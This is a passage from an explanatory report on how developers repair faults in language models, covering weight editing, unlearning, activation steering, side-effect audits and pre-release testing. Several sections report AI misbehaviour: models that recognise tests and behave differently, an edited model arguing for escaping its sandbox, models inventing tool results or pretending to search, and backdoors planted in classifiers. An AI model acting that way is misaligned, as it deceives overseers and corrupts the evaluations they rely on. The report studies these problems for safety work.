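This is good evidence that locating a fault can help when it is in one place. When Jin and colleagues planted the same fault in three layers, they had to switch off 315 components, and 148 had to stay off. The model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 79.5 to 64.5. Ordinary training doesn't confine a fault to eight units, so the three-layer case is probably more realistic.

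Knowing where a model stores information can also mislead developers when the information is correct but the model fails to use it. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) studied six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions. For statements containing a negation, such as "Paris is not in France", a simple classifier could determine almost perfectly from a model's internal activity whether the statement was true. Several base models still answered poorly, and post-training corrected their answers. Editing a stored fact would not have helped these models, because the fault lay in how they turned the information into an answer. The study examined post-training rather than weight editing, so this evidence is indirect, but it gives developers reason to check whether a wrong answer comes from the stored information or from how the model uses it before they choose a repair.

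### Backdoors and misleading cues in image classifiers

ROME needs a subject, such as the Space Needle, and a new answer. Many faults can't be described this way. Flattery, for example, has no particular subject, and its correct replacement depends on the conversation. Some faults in image classifiers are easier to describe because one visible feature triggers them.

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in an image classifier by adding doctored images to its training data. The classifier then gives the attacker's chosen label to any image containing a certain pattern, called the trigger. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) repaired such classifiers with the same type of update as ROME. Their method estimates which layer contributes most to the error, edits that layer so that an image with the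 trigger produces the activity that a clean copy already produced, and checks again. The table shows the results for a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Repair | Triggered images that got the attacker's label | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.24% | 69.05% |
| Fine-tuning on 20 cleaned images | 21.86% | 68.42% |
| Editing with 1 cleaned image | 1.61% | 66.77% |
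| Editing with 20 cleaned images | 0.12% | 68.84% |

Removing backdoors is one of the clearest successes for weight editing. In a classifier with triggers in several positions, an edit based on a trigger in one corner also worked on triggers elsewhere. It reduced the attack's success rate from over 99% to 6.4% in that corner and to about 9% in three other positions.

Yang and colleagues also repaired a fault that nobody had planted. In a collection of skin-lesion photographs, some pictures of benign lesions contained coloured patches, and a classifier had learned to use the patches as a clue. It was right about 87.5% of these pictures but only 61.5% of comparable pictures without patches. After edits based on ten cleaned images, the gap of 26 points shrank to 1.5. The edits removed the advantage the classifier had gained from the patches, which matters because a hospital might otherwise trust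 the higher figure. They didn't make the classifier better at recognising lesions, since its accuracy on pictures without patches was 61% afterwards.

These repairs probably work so well because the classifier already produces the right activity for the clean image, so the edit only has to make the doctored image produce the same activity. The developer therefore needs to know what the misleading feature is and to have an example with and without it, and has neither when the backdoor is unknown.

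### Memorised text

Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, which may be private or under copyright. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) tried to stop this in OLMo-7B, a research model with public training data. Each unit in an MLP adds a list of numbers to the model's activity, and some of these lists make a particular word more likely. When a unit's list favoured the next word of a memorised passage, they altered the list so that it no longer did. Switching the unit off would also have removed everything else it contributes.

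The researchers' choice of passages shows why realistic testing matters. In an easy test, which gave the model the correct preceding words at every step, 6,831 passages seemed to be memorised. When the model had to continue by itself from the opening words, it reproduced only 634 of them closely enough to count as memorised, and the researchers used those for their edits.

With at most five changes per passage, the model still reproduced 14.5% of the passages in one standard attempt and 24.45% in at least one of 21 attempts. A developer who tried each passage only once would have missed two fifths of these failures. Allowing 20 changes reduced the second figure to 2.05% but had worse side effects. In other contexts where the model had correctly predicted the same words, five changes disrupted 19% of the predictions and 20 changes disrupted 53%. An edit meant to stop the model from reciting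 the opening of *Pride and Prejudice* might therefore make it avoid the word "truth" where it belongs.

The damage barely showed on general tests, with five changes moving scores on three common benchmarks by less than 0.4 points. An older method, REVS, disrupted only 4% of the contexts that needed the same words, but it left 32% of the passages recoverable. On three other models, REVS was also better than the newer method at stopping the recitation, so the results don't show that either method is better in general.

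Those figures come from editing one passage, measuring the result and then restoring the original weights. Hakimi and colleagues also made 100 edits to the same model without restoring the weights. After 50 edits, the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, had risen by 1.3 from a starting value of 16.6. After 100, it had risen by 53 on average, and the model's score on a test of factual questions had fallen by 15 points. The same 100 edits raised perplexity by 1.5 in one order and by 108 in another, so a developer could not assume from 50 safe edits that the next would also be safe.

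### Unwanted claims by language models

GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight language model, sometimes claims to be Claude, another company's model, when a prompt is designed to elicit that claim. Jin and colleagues treated this as a fault and removed it from a copy of the model. They switched off components until the false claim disappeared, then restored those that could be turned back on without the claim returning. Only four components had to stay off, and the edited model's scores on three general benchmarks stayed within about one point of the original model's.

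The researchers also removed claims about identity, training cut-off date and the amount of text a model can handle, in nine experiments across two models. The experiments show that one behaviour can have several sources. When the researchers disabled the components that made Qwen give its own name, it began to identify itself as Alibaba, the company that makes it. The claim went away only after they found and disabled another group of components. In this case, the score for following instructions fell moderately, from 82.1 to 79.1.

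All nine experiments succeeded on their held-out tests, but each test had only three prompts. A model that still made the unwanted claim 60% of the time would pass such a test about once in 16 attempts. Switching off a component can also stop a false statement without supplying the true one. That may be enough for a model that claims to be Claude, but the rail company's chatbot also has to give the correct refund policy.

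### Unlearning

Most methods for making a model unlearn something use further training rather than editing. They need a "forget" set of material to remove and a "retain" set of examples of what the model should still be able to do.

The simplest objective reverses ordinary training on the forget set. Normally, training reduces the loss, which is low when the model gives the right text a high probability. Unlearning can instead minimise

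$$L_{\text{retain}} - \lambda L_{\text{forget}}$$

where $\lambda$ controls how strongly the model moves away from the unwanted text. The difficulty is that the loss on the forget set has no upper limit. If the loss is $-\log p$ and the probability $p$ of the unwanted text falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the loss rises from 0.69 to 4.6, and training can keep pushing it higher long after the text has become unlikely. This can damage the rest of the model.

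A gentler objective adapts preference optimisation, using only the bad reply:

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p}{p_0}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability the original model assigned to the unwanted text, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the training pressure fades. This quantity approaches zero as $p$ does, leaving little for further training to gain. The developer usually still adds the retain set to protect other abilities.

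Training can also replace the unwanted answer, for example with "I don't know" or with what a person unfamiliar with the subject might write. Another approach trains the model so that text about the forbidden subject produces meaningless internal activity, while text from the retain set produces the same activity as before.

All these objectives reward a change in how the model handles particular texts, and none directly measures what remains in the weights. Suppose a woman asks a company to delete her home address from its chatbot, and after unlearning, the chatbot no longer gives the address when asked. The address may be gone, or the chatbot may have learned not to say it. The fairest comparison is with a model that never saw the address. If determined testers can recover more of the address from the unlearned model than from that one, training has hidden the address rather than removed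 it.

Suppressed knowledge can often be recovered. Jin and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that behaviour suppressed by an unlearning method often remains in the model. Hakimi and colleagues say their own edits reduce reproduction of a passage but do not establish that the model has lost the information. In a related problem, Dubiński and colleagues' retrained models misbehaved again when a prompt resembled their bad training data.

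Whether an edit removes knowledge or only hides it matters more when outsiders have the weights. A company that runs its own chatbot can supplement hiding with filters and account limits, and watch for people trying to get around them. It can do none of this after releasing the weights, so only removal gives lasting protection. Hiding is also a poor response to a deletion request, because the company still holds the information.

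Some researchers are trying to make removal easier by preparing for it during training. Jin and colleagues describe methods, including work by Anthropic and AE Studio, that direct a chosen ability into a part of the model set aside for it, which a developer could later remove. The developer then doesn't have to search for scattered components, but does have to decide before training what it may want to remove, so these methods can't help with a failure nobody expected.

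### Has any developer edited the weights of a deployed product?

No developer appears to have publicly reported using weight editing to correct a deployed product. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic reported rollbacks, new instructions, filters, tighter containment and retraining after the failures of 2025 and 2026. A company could have edited a model without announcing it, but we can't judge whether this worked without published results.

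Large developers have good reasons to prefer other methods. A chatbot with a search tool can look up a changed fact, and a developer can put an important correction in the system prompt within minutes. Flattery and attempts to escape a sandbox don't have the single subject or visible trigger that made the best edits possible. Edits may also weaken when the developer trains the model further, as facts edited into GPT-2 XL did. OpenAI would therefore have had to recheck every edit to GPT-4o after each major update.

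Editing may suit a smaller company that runs its own copy of an open-weight model and can't afford to retrain it. If the company wanted to remove one false claim, it could test the edited copy on its customers' questions, in all their languages, before deploying it.

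## Can a fault be suppressed by changing the model's internal activity as it runs?

Unlike weight edits and retraining, steering changes only a model's internal activity as it runs, so a developer can adjust it or switch it off at once. Most of the evidence on steering comes from open-weight models far smaller than those behind the leading chatbots. Most of it also concerns adding a topic or trait to a model's answers, whereas correcting a fault usually requires removing one.

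### How steering works

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to flatter its users less. The simplest method, which Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, call difference-in-means, starts with two sets of responses, one flattering and one plain. The developer runs the model on both sets and records the activity at one layer, which is a list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). Subtracting the plain average from the flattering average gives a direction, $v$. When the model later answers users, software replaces the activity $h$ at that layer with

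$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ makes the model flatter more and a negative one makes it flatter less.

For example, suppose each list has just two numbers, and the average is $(4,3)$ for flattering responses and $(1,2)$ for plain ones, so the difference is $v = (3,1)$. Suppose also that the first number causes flattery and the second helps the model keep to the user's question.

| $\alpha$ | Flattering response | Response that was already plain |
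|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 3) | (1, 2) |
| −0.5 | (2.5, 2.5) | (−0.5, 1.5) |
| −1 | (1, 2) | (−2, 1) |
| −3 | (−5, 0) | (−8, −1) |

At $\alpha = -1$, steering moves the flattering response exactly to the plain average. At $-3$, it suppresses flattery further but erases the second number. The later layers have also probably never received a value like −5, so the text may stray from the question or stop making sense. The right-hand column shows that the same vector also pushes a good response out of its normal range.

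Wu and colleagues measured this trade-off while adding concepts to a model's answers. For every method whose strength they varied, stronger steering made the model worse at following the user's instruction.

### Sparse autoencoders

With a sparse autoencoder, researchers can find directions without first collecting examples of each fault. The autoencoder is a separate network that converts the model's activity into a much longer list of "features", nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original activity from that list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises active features. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used autoencoders with about 131,000 features, only about ten of them active at a time, on the open-weight model Gemma-2-9B. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as baseball or the Golden Gate Bridge.

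Each feature has its own direction, $d$, in the model's activity. Jørgensen and Hansen steer by clamping, which means fixing a feature's strength at a chosen value $c$ whatever the input. If its strength would otherwise have been $z$, their procedure amounts to

$$h' = h + (c - z)d$$

Clamping a flattery feature to zero would therefore subtract a lot from the model's internal activity during a very flattering response and nothing when the feature is inactive. This avoids the damage shown in the right-hand column above if the feature tracks only flattery.

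In a 2024 study, Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether feature steering could reduce social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then in commercial use. Moderate steering could change the model's bias scores with little loss of ability, but stronger steering reduced its ability more. Steering some features also changed kinds of bias that their labels didn't mention, so the labels were a poor guide to the effects of steering.

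Steering works better when features have better labels. Many existing labels were written by AI models, so Jørgensen and Hansen matched features with the tags people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They also chose a strength for each feature separately. With several of the sites' tags, steering worked about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, but still not as well as a prompt. The test favoured steering because they kept only the best matches between features and tags, whereas a developer starts with a particular fault and may find that no feature corresponds to it.

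### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a difference-in-means direction for a character trait. Software can extract one from just a written description of the trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In the method introduced in *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), the model answers a set of questions under instructions to show the trait and again under instructions to avoid it. The vector is the difference in average activity between the two sets of answers. Subtracting it from the model's internal activity is meant to suppress a trait that fine-tuning has introduced by accident.

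Chen, Arditi and colleagues also used these vectors to stop a model from learning an unwanted trait. They added the trait's vector during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards. Because the vector already supplied the trait, the training data put less pressure on the weights to learn it. They reported that this preserved general ability better than subtracting the vector after fine-tuning. Inoculation prompting relies on the same reasoning, so a developer would have to check whether the trait comes back when prompts resemble those used in training.

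Later tests of persona vectors have been less encouraging. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran the original code on three small open-weight models to make them evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up. They compared methods at the same level of coherence, so that no method could score higher by making the output less coherent. Persona vectors scored 29 to 35 out of 100 for showing the trait, while prompting the model to show it scored 72 to 96. These tests only tried to strengthen traits, and subtracting the vector to suppress a trait may work better or worse.

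### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

AxBench compared the main methods on the same test. A model must answer an ordinary instruction while working one of 500 concepts into its answer. An AI judge scores the answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a fluent answer that features the concept but ignores the instruction scores zero. Averaged over two sizes of Gemma-2, prompting scored 0.894, LoRA 0.615, difference-in-means 0.239 and autoencoder features 0.165.

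Researchers have since improved steering by training the vectors instead of just subtracting averages. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) train each vector's direction and strength together in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*. Their method changes the activity at only a few tokens at the beginning and end of the prompt, and not at the tokens the model generates.

Heyman and Vandeputte noted that a prompt changes a model's activity strongly at some tokens and barely at others. So they trained a simple formula to imitate successful prompts by setting the steering strength separately for each token, at every layer. The table shows AxBench scores for Gemma-2-9B.

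| Method | Score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder feature, 2025 | 0.191 |
| Difference-in-means, 2025 | 0.322 |
| LoRA fine-tuning, 2025 | 0.602 |
| Trained vector at a few prompt tokens, 2026 | 0.905 |
| Prompting, 2025 | 1.075 |
| Token-by-token steering at every layer, 2026 | 1.120 |

The best trained steering methods now add a concept about as well as prompting does. Much of the gain came from imitating prompts and steering at every layer, since a version that used the same strength at every token already scored 1.053. The result depends on the model and the task. Bao and colleagues' method beat prompting on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-32B but not on Gemma-2-9B. When Heyman and Vandeputte steered Gemma-2-9B to follow formatting instructions, it complied at most 72% of the time, compared with 86% for prompting.

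Fine-tuning may also work better than the first AxBench results suggested. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), LoRA fine-tuning scored 0.914 on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.867 for a steering method called a shift adapter. LoRA had scored about 0.64 on that model in the original benchmark, although the two set-ups differed.

A model can score high on AxBench even when steering has seriously damaged its other abilities. Bao and colleagues gave steered models arithmetic word problems and measured how many they still solved.

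| Condition | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No added concept | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| Concept added by prompting | 88.6% | 93.4% |
| Concept added by steering a few prompt tokens | 68.4% | 78.2% |
| Concept added by steering every token | 8.6% | 6.6% |

Models naturally do somewhat worse at arithmetic when they also have to mention an unrelated subject, but prompting them to do so lowered performance by only about four percentage points. Steering every token made the models almost useless at the task. Steering only a few tokens prevented most of that damage but still lowered performance by 19 to 25 points. A correction might need gentler steering than this.

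None of these comparisons measures how well steering removes a fault. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) come closer, because they try to stop LLaMA-3 8B from defaulting to English. They add directions associated with Hindi or Spanish and suppress those associated with English, and they report better results in the chosen language on tasks such as translation and summarisation. But checking whether a response is in English is much easier than checking whether it is flattering.

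### Edits that help one answer and harm another

Changing a model's internal activity can correct its answer to one question but make its answer to another wrong. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, using multiple-choice reasoning questions and Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. Rewording a question occasionally made the model switch from the right answer to a wrong one. To reverse this, they recorded the output of one attention component on the original question, subtracted its output on the reworded question, and added the difference while the model processed the reworded version. Each question therefore got its own edit, which should work better than using one vector for all of them.

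In an exploratory sample of 357 reworded questions, 11 had clearly become failures, and the edit corrected two of them. The table shows the edit's effect on the answer margin, which is the model's score for the right option minus its score for a leading wrong one. Each figure averages the gain from applying the edit to the reworded question and the loss from applying the reverse edit to the original.

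| What rewording had done | Reworded questions | Average effect on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Made the answer wrong | 11 | +1.18 |
| Left it right with a smaller margin | 154 | +0.38 |
| Left it right with a larger margin | 160 | −0.40 |
| All reworded questions | 357 | +0.05 |

The edit helped where rewording had hurt the model and did harm where rewording had helped. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so the overall average was only 0.05. An edit can reduce the model's margin without changing its answer, but it can also change the answer. In one of 13 later checks, the researchers had moved the right answer from D to B but still used activity from the old order, and the edit made the model abandon the correct B.

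Hu and colleagues then settled on their method in advance and tested it on 250 new questions. It corrected 13 of 27 failures, while 108 random edits of the same size corrected none, so the effect is real. But the average benefit over all the reworded questions was again too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the failures also depended on the order of the answer options. Of the 32 rewordings that caused a failure, 28 did so in only one of the four orders tested.

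An average can mislead a product's developer in the same way. Suppose steering prevents 6 of the 12 false promises that the rail company's chatbot makes in every 100 conversations, but causes 5 new ones in the other 88. Five passengers who would have got the right answer now get a wrong one, but the failure rate still falls from 12% to 11%, so the correction looks weak but harmless. To detect the harm, the developer has to compare the same conversations with and without steering and count the new failures separately.

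A chatbot also couldn't use this study's edit as it stands, because the edit requires a version of the question that the model already answers correctly. A developer doesn't have one when a passenger asks something new.

### Is steering ready for released products?

Anthropic showed that it could serve a steered model to the public when it released "Golden Gate Claude" for a day in May 2024. In this version of Claude 3 Sonnet, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was turned up so far that the model kept bringing the bridge into its answers. The demonstration deliberately created a strange behaviour. Anthropic has also used steering for diagnosis. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test to see whether it then behaved worse.

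Neither case involved correcting a product, and OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic did not list steering among their repairs after the failures of 2025 and 2026. Jørgensen and Hansen are sceptical about using it in products. They describe feature steering as controlled damage to a model, which makes it less useful in production than in research.

The best argument for steering is that users may find it harder to override than an instruction. When Bao and colleagues added requests to the user's prompt telling the model to avoid the concept it was supposed to include, prompting was the easiest method to override, and steering was harder. But the vectors that were hardest to override were applied to every token, and these also harmed the model's arithmetic the most. Reducing their strength to 80% or 50% didn't solve the problem.

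Steering can also reinforce an instruction in the prompt. On Gemma-2-9B, Heyman and Vandeputte raised compliance with formatting instructions from 86% with a prompt alone to 93% by adding steering, with almost no loss of coherence. The same combination made some other models less coherent.

For most urgent corrections, a developer would do better to change the system prompt first. This is just as quick and did much less harm in the arithmetic tests. Steering is worth trying when users keep getting around the instruction and retraining will take weeks.

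## How are the side effects of a fix found, and how much testing is enough?

The steered models that scored well on AxBench had become much worse at arithmetic, and researchers found this only because they also gave the models arithmetic problems. A fixed benchmark measures only what its makers thought to test, so a developer who relies on benchmarks has to guess what a side effect might be before they can find it.

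Many benchmarks also score only a small part of each answer. To measure a personality trait, for example, a tester may ask whether the model agrees with a statement and record only the probability that the answer begins with "Yes". Two models can both answer "Yes" and then give very different reasons, which this test does not measure.

### Comparing the old and new models' answers

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that doesn't require guessing the side effect in advance. The old and new models both answer a large collection of prompts, sorted into groups on similar subjects. For each group, GPT-5 reads about 20 answers from each model and writes a short description of how they differ, for instance that the new model's answers are vaguer.

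That description might only reflect chance differences in the answers GPT-5 read, so a second AI model tests it on answers to other prompts from the same group. This judge reads the description and one answer at a time, with no label showing which model wrote the answer, and scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the old model. Pope and colleagues then calculate the AUC, the chance that a random answer from the old model scores higher than a random answer from the new one. The AUC is about 0.5 for a useless description and 1 for a perfect one.

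Testing many descriptions creates a further problem. With 135 descriptions and a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, about seven would pass even if the two models were identical. The audit deals with this by using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It ranks the descriptions by p-value, which is the probability that a useless description would do at least this well, and finds the largest rank $i$ for which

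$$p_{(i)} \le 0.05 \times \frac{i}{135}$$

It accepts every description up to that rank. If only one description passes, its p-value has to be below about 0.0004. If 41 pass, the weakest needs a p-value below about 0.015, and about two of the 41 may be false.

Pope and colleagues tested the audit on differences they had created themselves. They instructed a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas, such as someone who wants power or someone who believes in Hinduism, and compared it with the same model without the instruction. The audit identified the persona in every run, even from prompts about other subjects. This was a fairly easy test because such instructions change a large share of a model's answers.

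### What the audit found after three changes

The researchers then audited three modified open-weight models, none of them a deployed product. The first was a version of Llama 3.1 that had been further trained on another model's written reasoning. The second was a copy of Llama 3 in which they had changed ten facts with ROME, the weight-editing method. The third was a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to unlearn Harry Potter.

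The table shows how many descriptions passed, averaged over three runs. The personality prompts asked about traits and values, the sentence openings came from Wikipedia, and the factual questions covered common misconceptions.

| Change | Personality prompts (135 descriptions) | Sentence openings (50 descriptions) | Factual questions (15 descriptions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on written reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
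| Ten ROME edits | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

On the standard personality benchmark, the ten ROME edits changed the probability of agreeing with a statement by only about 1.5 percentage points on average across 135 traits. But the audit found that the edited model often brought up Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and that it frequently turned entertainers into political figures when completing sentences about them. One of the edits had changed a man's place of death to Tirana, the capital of Albania, and another had changed someone's to Tajikistan, so the edits had probably affected what the model wrote about unrelated subjects.

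The edited model was also more willing to justify harm or deception. In answers about escaping a sandbox, it more often called the sandbox a prison and argued for getting out. But the benchmark score for that trait had improved by about one point.

The topic drift is well supported. The description of entertainers becoming political figures had an AUC of 0.88, which means a judge using it would rank a pair of answers correctly 88% of the time. The evidence for ethical drift is weaker, because the description of the sandbox answers had an AUC of only 0.58, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. GPT-5 also summarised the descriptions into broad themes such as ethical drift, and the researchers did not test those themes separately. Another set of ten facts might cause different or fewer side effects.

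A standard check for model editing measures how well unrelated facts about similar subjects survive. Here the average score was 0.80, where 1 would mean no change. A developer could have told from that score that the edits had spread, but not that the model was now describing singers as Soviet dissidents.

The audit results for the unlearned model depended heavily on the choice of prompts. A developer who used only the personality prompts would have found no side effects. When given the sentence openings, the model wrote vaguer and less accurate completions and sometimes left blanks. The damage was mild, but it had spread to other subjects, since none of the confirmed descriptions mentioned Harry Potter. The rail company in the earlier example would therefore need to audit its refund fix with questions from its own passengers.

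The number of descriptions that pass also depends on the judge. For the ROME edits, an average of 29 descriptions per prompt collection passed with the main judge, but 14 and 17 passed with two other AI judges. The changes with the largest effects were the same under all three. The audit examined single answers of about a paragraph, so it could miss problems that develop over a long conversation.

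An audit of the edited model cost roughly $20 in fees for the AI models that wrote and tested the descriptions, or about 10 cents per description, which is cheap enough to run after every correction. But the audit tested each description on at most a few hundred answers, so it detects changes in typical behaviour and will usually miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations.

### How many tests does a rare failure need?

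Suppose the rail company's developer tries the corrected chatbot in 3,000 conversations and finds no false promises. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{3000}$, which is 5% when $p$ is about 0.1%. The developer can therefore rule out only rates above about 0.1% with 95% confidence. A rate of 0.1% would produce 100,000 failures in 100 million conversations. In general, $n$ trials without a failure rule out rates above about $3/n$ with the same confidence.

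The developer can also use this rule to decide how much testing is enough. If the company expects a million conversations a year and would tolerate ten false promises, it has to rule out rates above 1 in 100,000. That takes about 300,000 test conversations without a failure. No practical number of ordinary tests is enough for a failure that must never happen, so the developer also needs targeted attacks on the system and safeguards that limit the damage.

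*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in how many failures they would cause in use.

Showing that a correction has reduced a rare failure takes even more data. To compare an old failure rate $p_1$ with a new one $p_2$, the developer needs approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

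conversations with each version. The number 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Conversations needed with each version |
|---|---|---|
| 12 in 100 | 6 in 100 | About 350 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 11,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | About 470,000 |

Whether a test is large enough depends on how many failures the developer sees. In the last row, 470,000 conversations would contain about 47 failures with the old version and 24 with the new one. With a tenth as much data, the developer would expect about five and two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

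These figures also depend on every conversation being graded correctly. If an automatic grader wrongly flags one good conversation in 1,000, the comparison in the last row would need nearly 7 million conversations with each version.

Developers can test with less data by extrapolating. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes scoring each query on a continuous scale of risk instead of as a pass or fail, then projecting how the risk grows when a model receives far more queries. This can help a developer who has seen no failures yet, but the projection is less reliable the more the test queries differ from what users will ask.

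### Tests that the model recognises

More tests won't help if the model behaves differently when it detects them. Suppose a chatbot misbehaves in 2% of ordinary conversations but never when it detects a test. If it detects 99% of the tests, the measured failure rate will be 0.02%, a hundred times too low, and a larger sample will only make the developer more confident in the wrong figure.

Advanced models can now easily recognise tests. In an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 classified records of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Many of the tests had obvious giveaways, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py".

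A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while taking one. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched the model's written reasoning for thoughts about how someone might be checking its work. These appeared in 62% to 76% of its attempts at alignment tests but in only 0.12% of real conversations. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, including o3's.

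This makes before-and-after comparisons unreliable as well. If retraining makes a model better at spotting tests, its score can improve while its behaviour in the product stays the same. Removing the most obvious clues helps, but a developer who writes tests by hand may not notice the rest. A more direct solution is to test the model on conversations that people have already had with the product.

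### Replaying real conversations

In a replay, the developer takes a sample of past conversations, removes the old model's last response from each and has the new model write a replacement. An AI grader then counts the failures. If a passenger once asked the rail company's chatbot about a cancelled train, the corrected version would receive the same question, along with everything the passenger had written before it.

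Williams and colleagues tested this method on the Thinking versions of GPT-5 and three of its successors, using about 1.3 million conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of its simulated conversations as tests, about the same as the 5.4% of real ones it labelled that way, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

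The researchers used the replays to forecast how common 20 kinds of misbehaviour would be after each release. The forecasts were fairly good, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. For example, if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000. The table shows five of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, including the worst and one of the best. "Calculator hacking" means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search.

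| Behaviour, per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Stating facts the model's reasoning indicates are untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecast for false claims about tools would have warned OpenAI of the problem. But the forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, and the replays also failed to predict the rise in responses that encourage emotional reliance. OpenAI had reported a large improvement in that behaviour after its October 2025 update. The update applied to ChatGPT's default model, not these Thinking models, so the increase doesn't show that the correction wore off. OpenAI still needs to keep measuring the behaviour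 after each release, because it can increase in other models.

For prohibited content such as hate or sexual material, the researchers compared the replays with OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 12 times, and the usual test did so seven times. But a developer can't know before release which rates will change that much.

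For GPT-5.4, the replay forecasts were better than simply predicting no change for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but no better on average. The method therefore failed the study's main planned test. The researchers had also revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, though before looking at the results they were trying to predict.

Most of the largest forecast errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product. When Williams and colleagues separated out this source of error, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since fixed what it suspects was the main difference, so later forecasts may be better. The study compared whole models and did not isolate the effect of any single correction. A developer could measure that effect by replaying the same conversations with and without the correction, and could record the predicted difference before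 release. None of the developers' corrections described earlier included such a prediction.

A developer who tests a fix by replaying conversations in which the model failed also has to replay them without the fix. OpenAI replayed such conversations with its long-running model and noted that the model would not necessarily attempt the same unwanted action again. If an uncorrected model repeats its mistake in only half of the replays, a useless fix will appear to halve the failure rate.

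Agents are harder to replay because they act on files and websites that have since changed, and running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had another AI model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. They gave this model a copy of the code the agent had worked on, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A GPT-5.4 judge then mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without these aids, so it could no longer tell them apart.

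Even a perfect replay of old conversations would miss some failures. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. It also replaces only one response, so it doesn't show how users would react or what the model would do next. Nor can old conversations show what people will ask once a product has new abilities.

Outsiders can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, but about 64% of the time the replays still correctly predicted which of two models would behave better. An independent tester could use WildChat for a rough check, but not to confirm a small improvement.

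### Releasing a fix in stages

After replaying old conversations, a developer can try a fix on new ones in a shadow run, where the new version receives live requests but users see only the old version's responses. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026), a survey of software that relies on predictions, notes that this can test a system's speed and the actions it proposes. A shadow run can't show what would happen after those actions, such as whether a passenger would accept the new answer or argue with it.

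To learn what a fix changed, the developer has to give it to some users and keep a randomly chosen group on the old version. Comparing this month with last month isn't enough. In OpenAI's data, misbehaviour rates often varied more during the life of a single model than between models, partly because OpenAI was also updating system prompts.

The size of the first stage determines what the developer can learn from it. Suppose a product has a million conversations a day, and the developer applies the fix to 1% of them and grades those conversations along with an equal number from the comparison group. If a failure that used to occur once in 10,000 conversations became ten times as common, the increase would show up in about a day. Confirming that the fix had halved the failure would take 47 days. Putting half of all conversations in each group would shorten that to about one day, but a harmful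 side effect would reach 50 times as many people.

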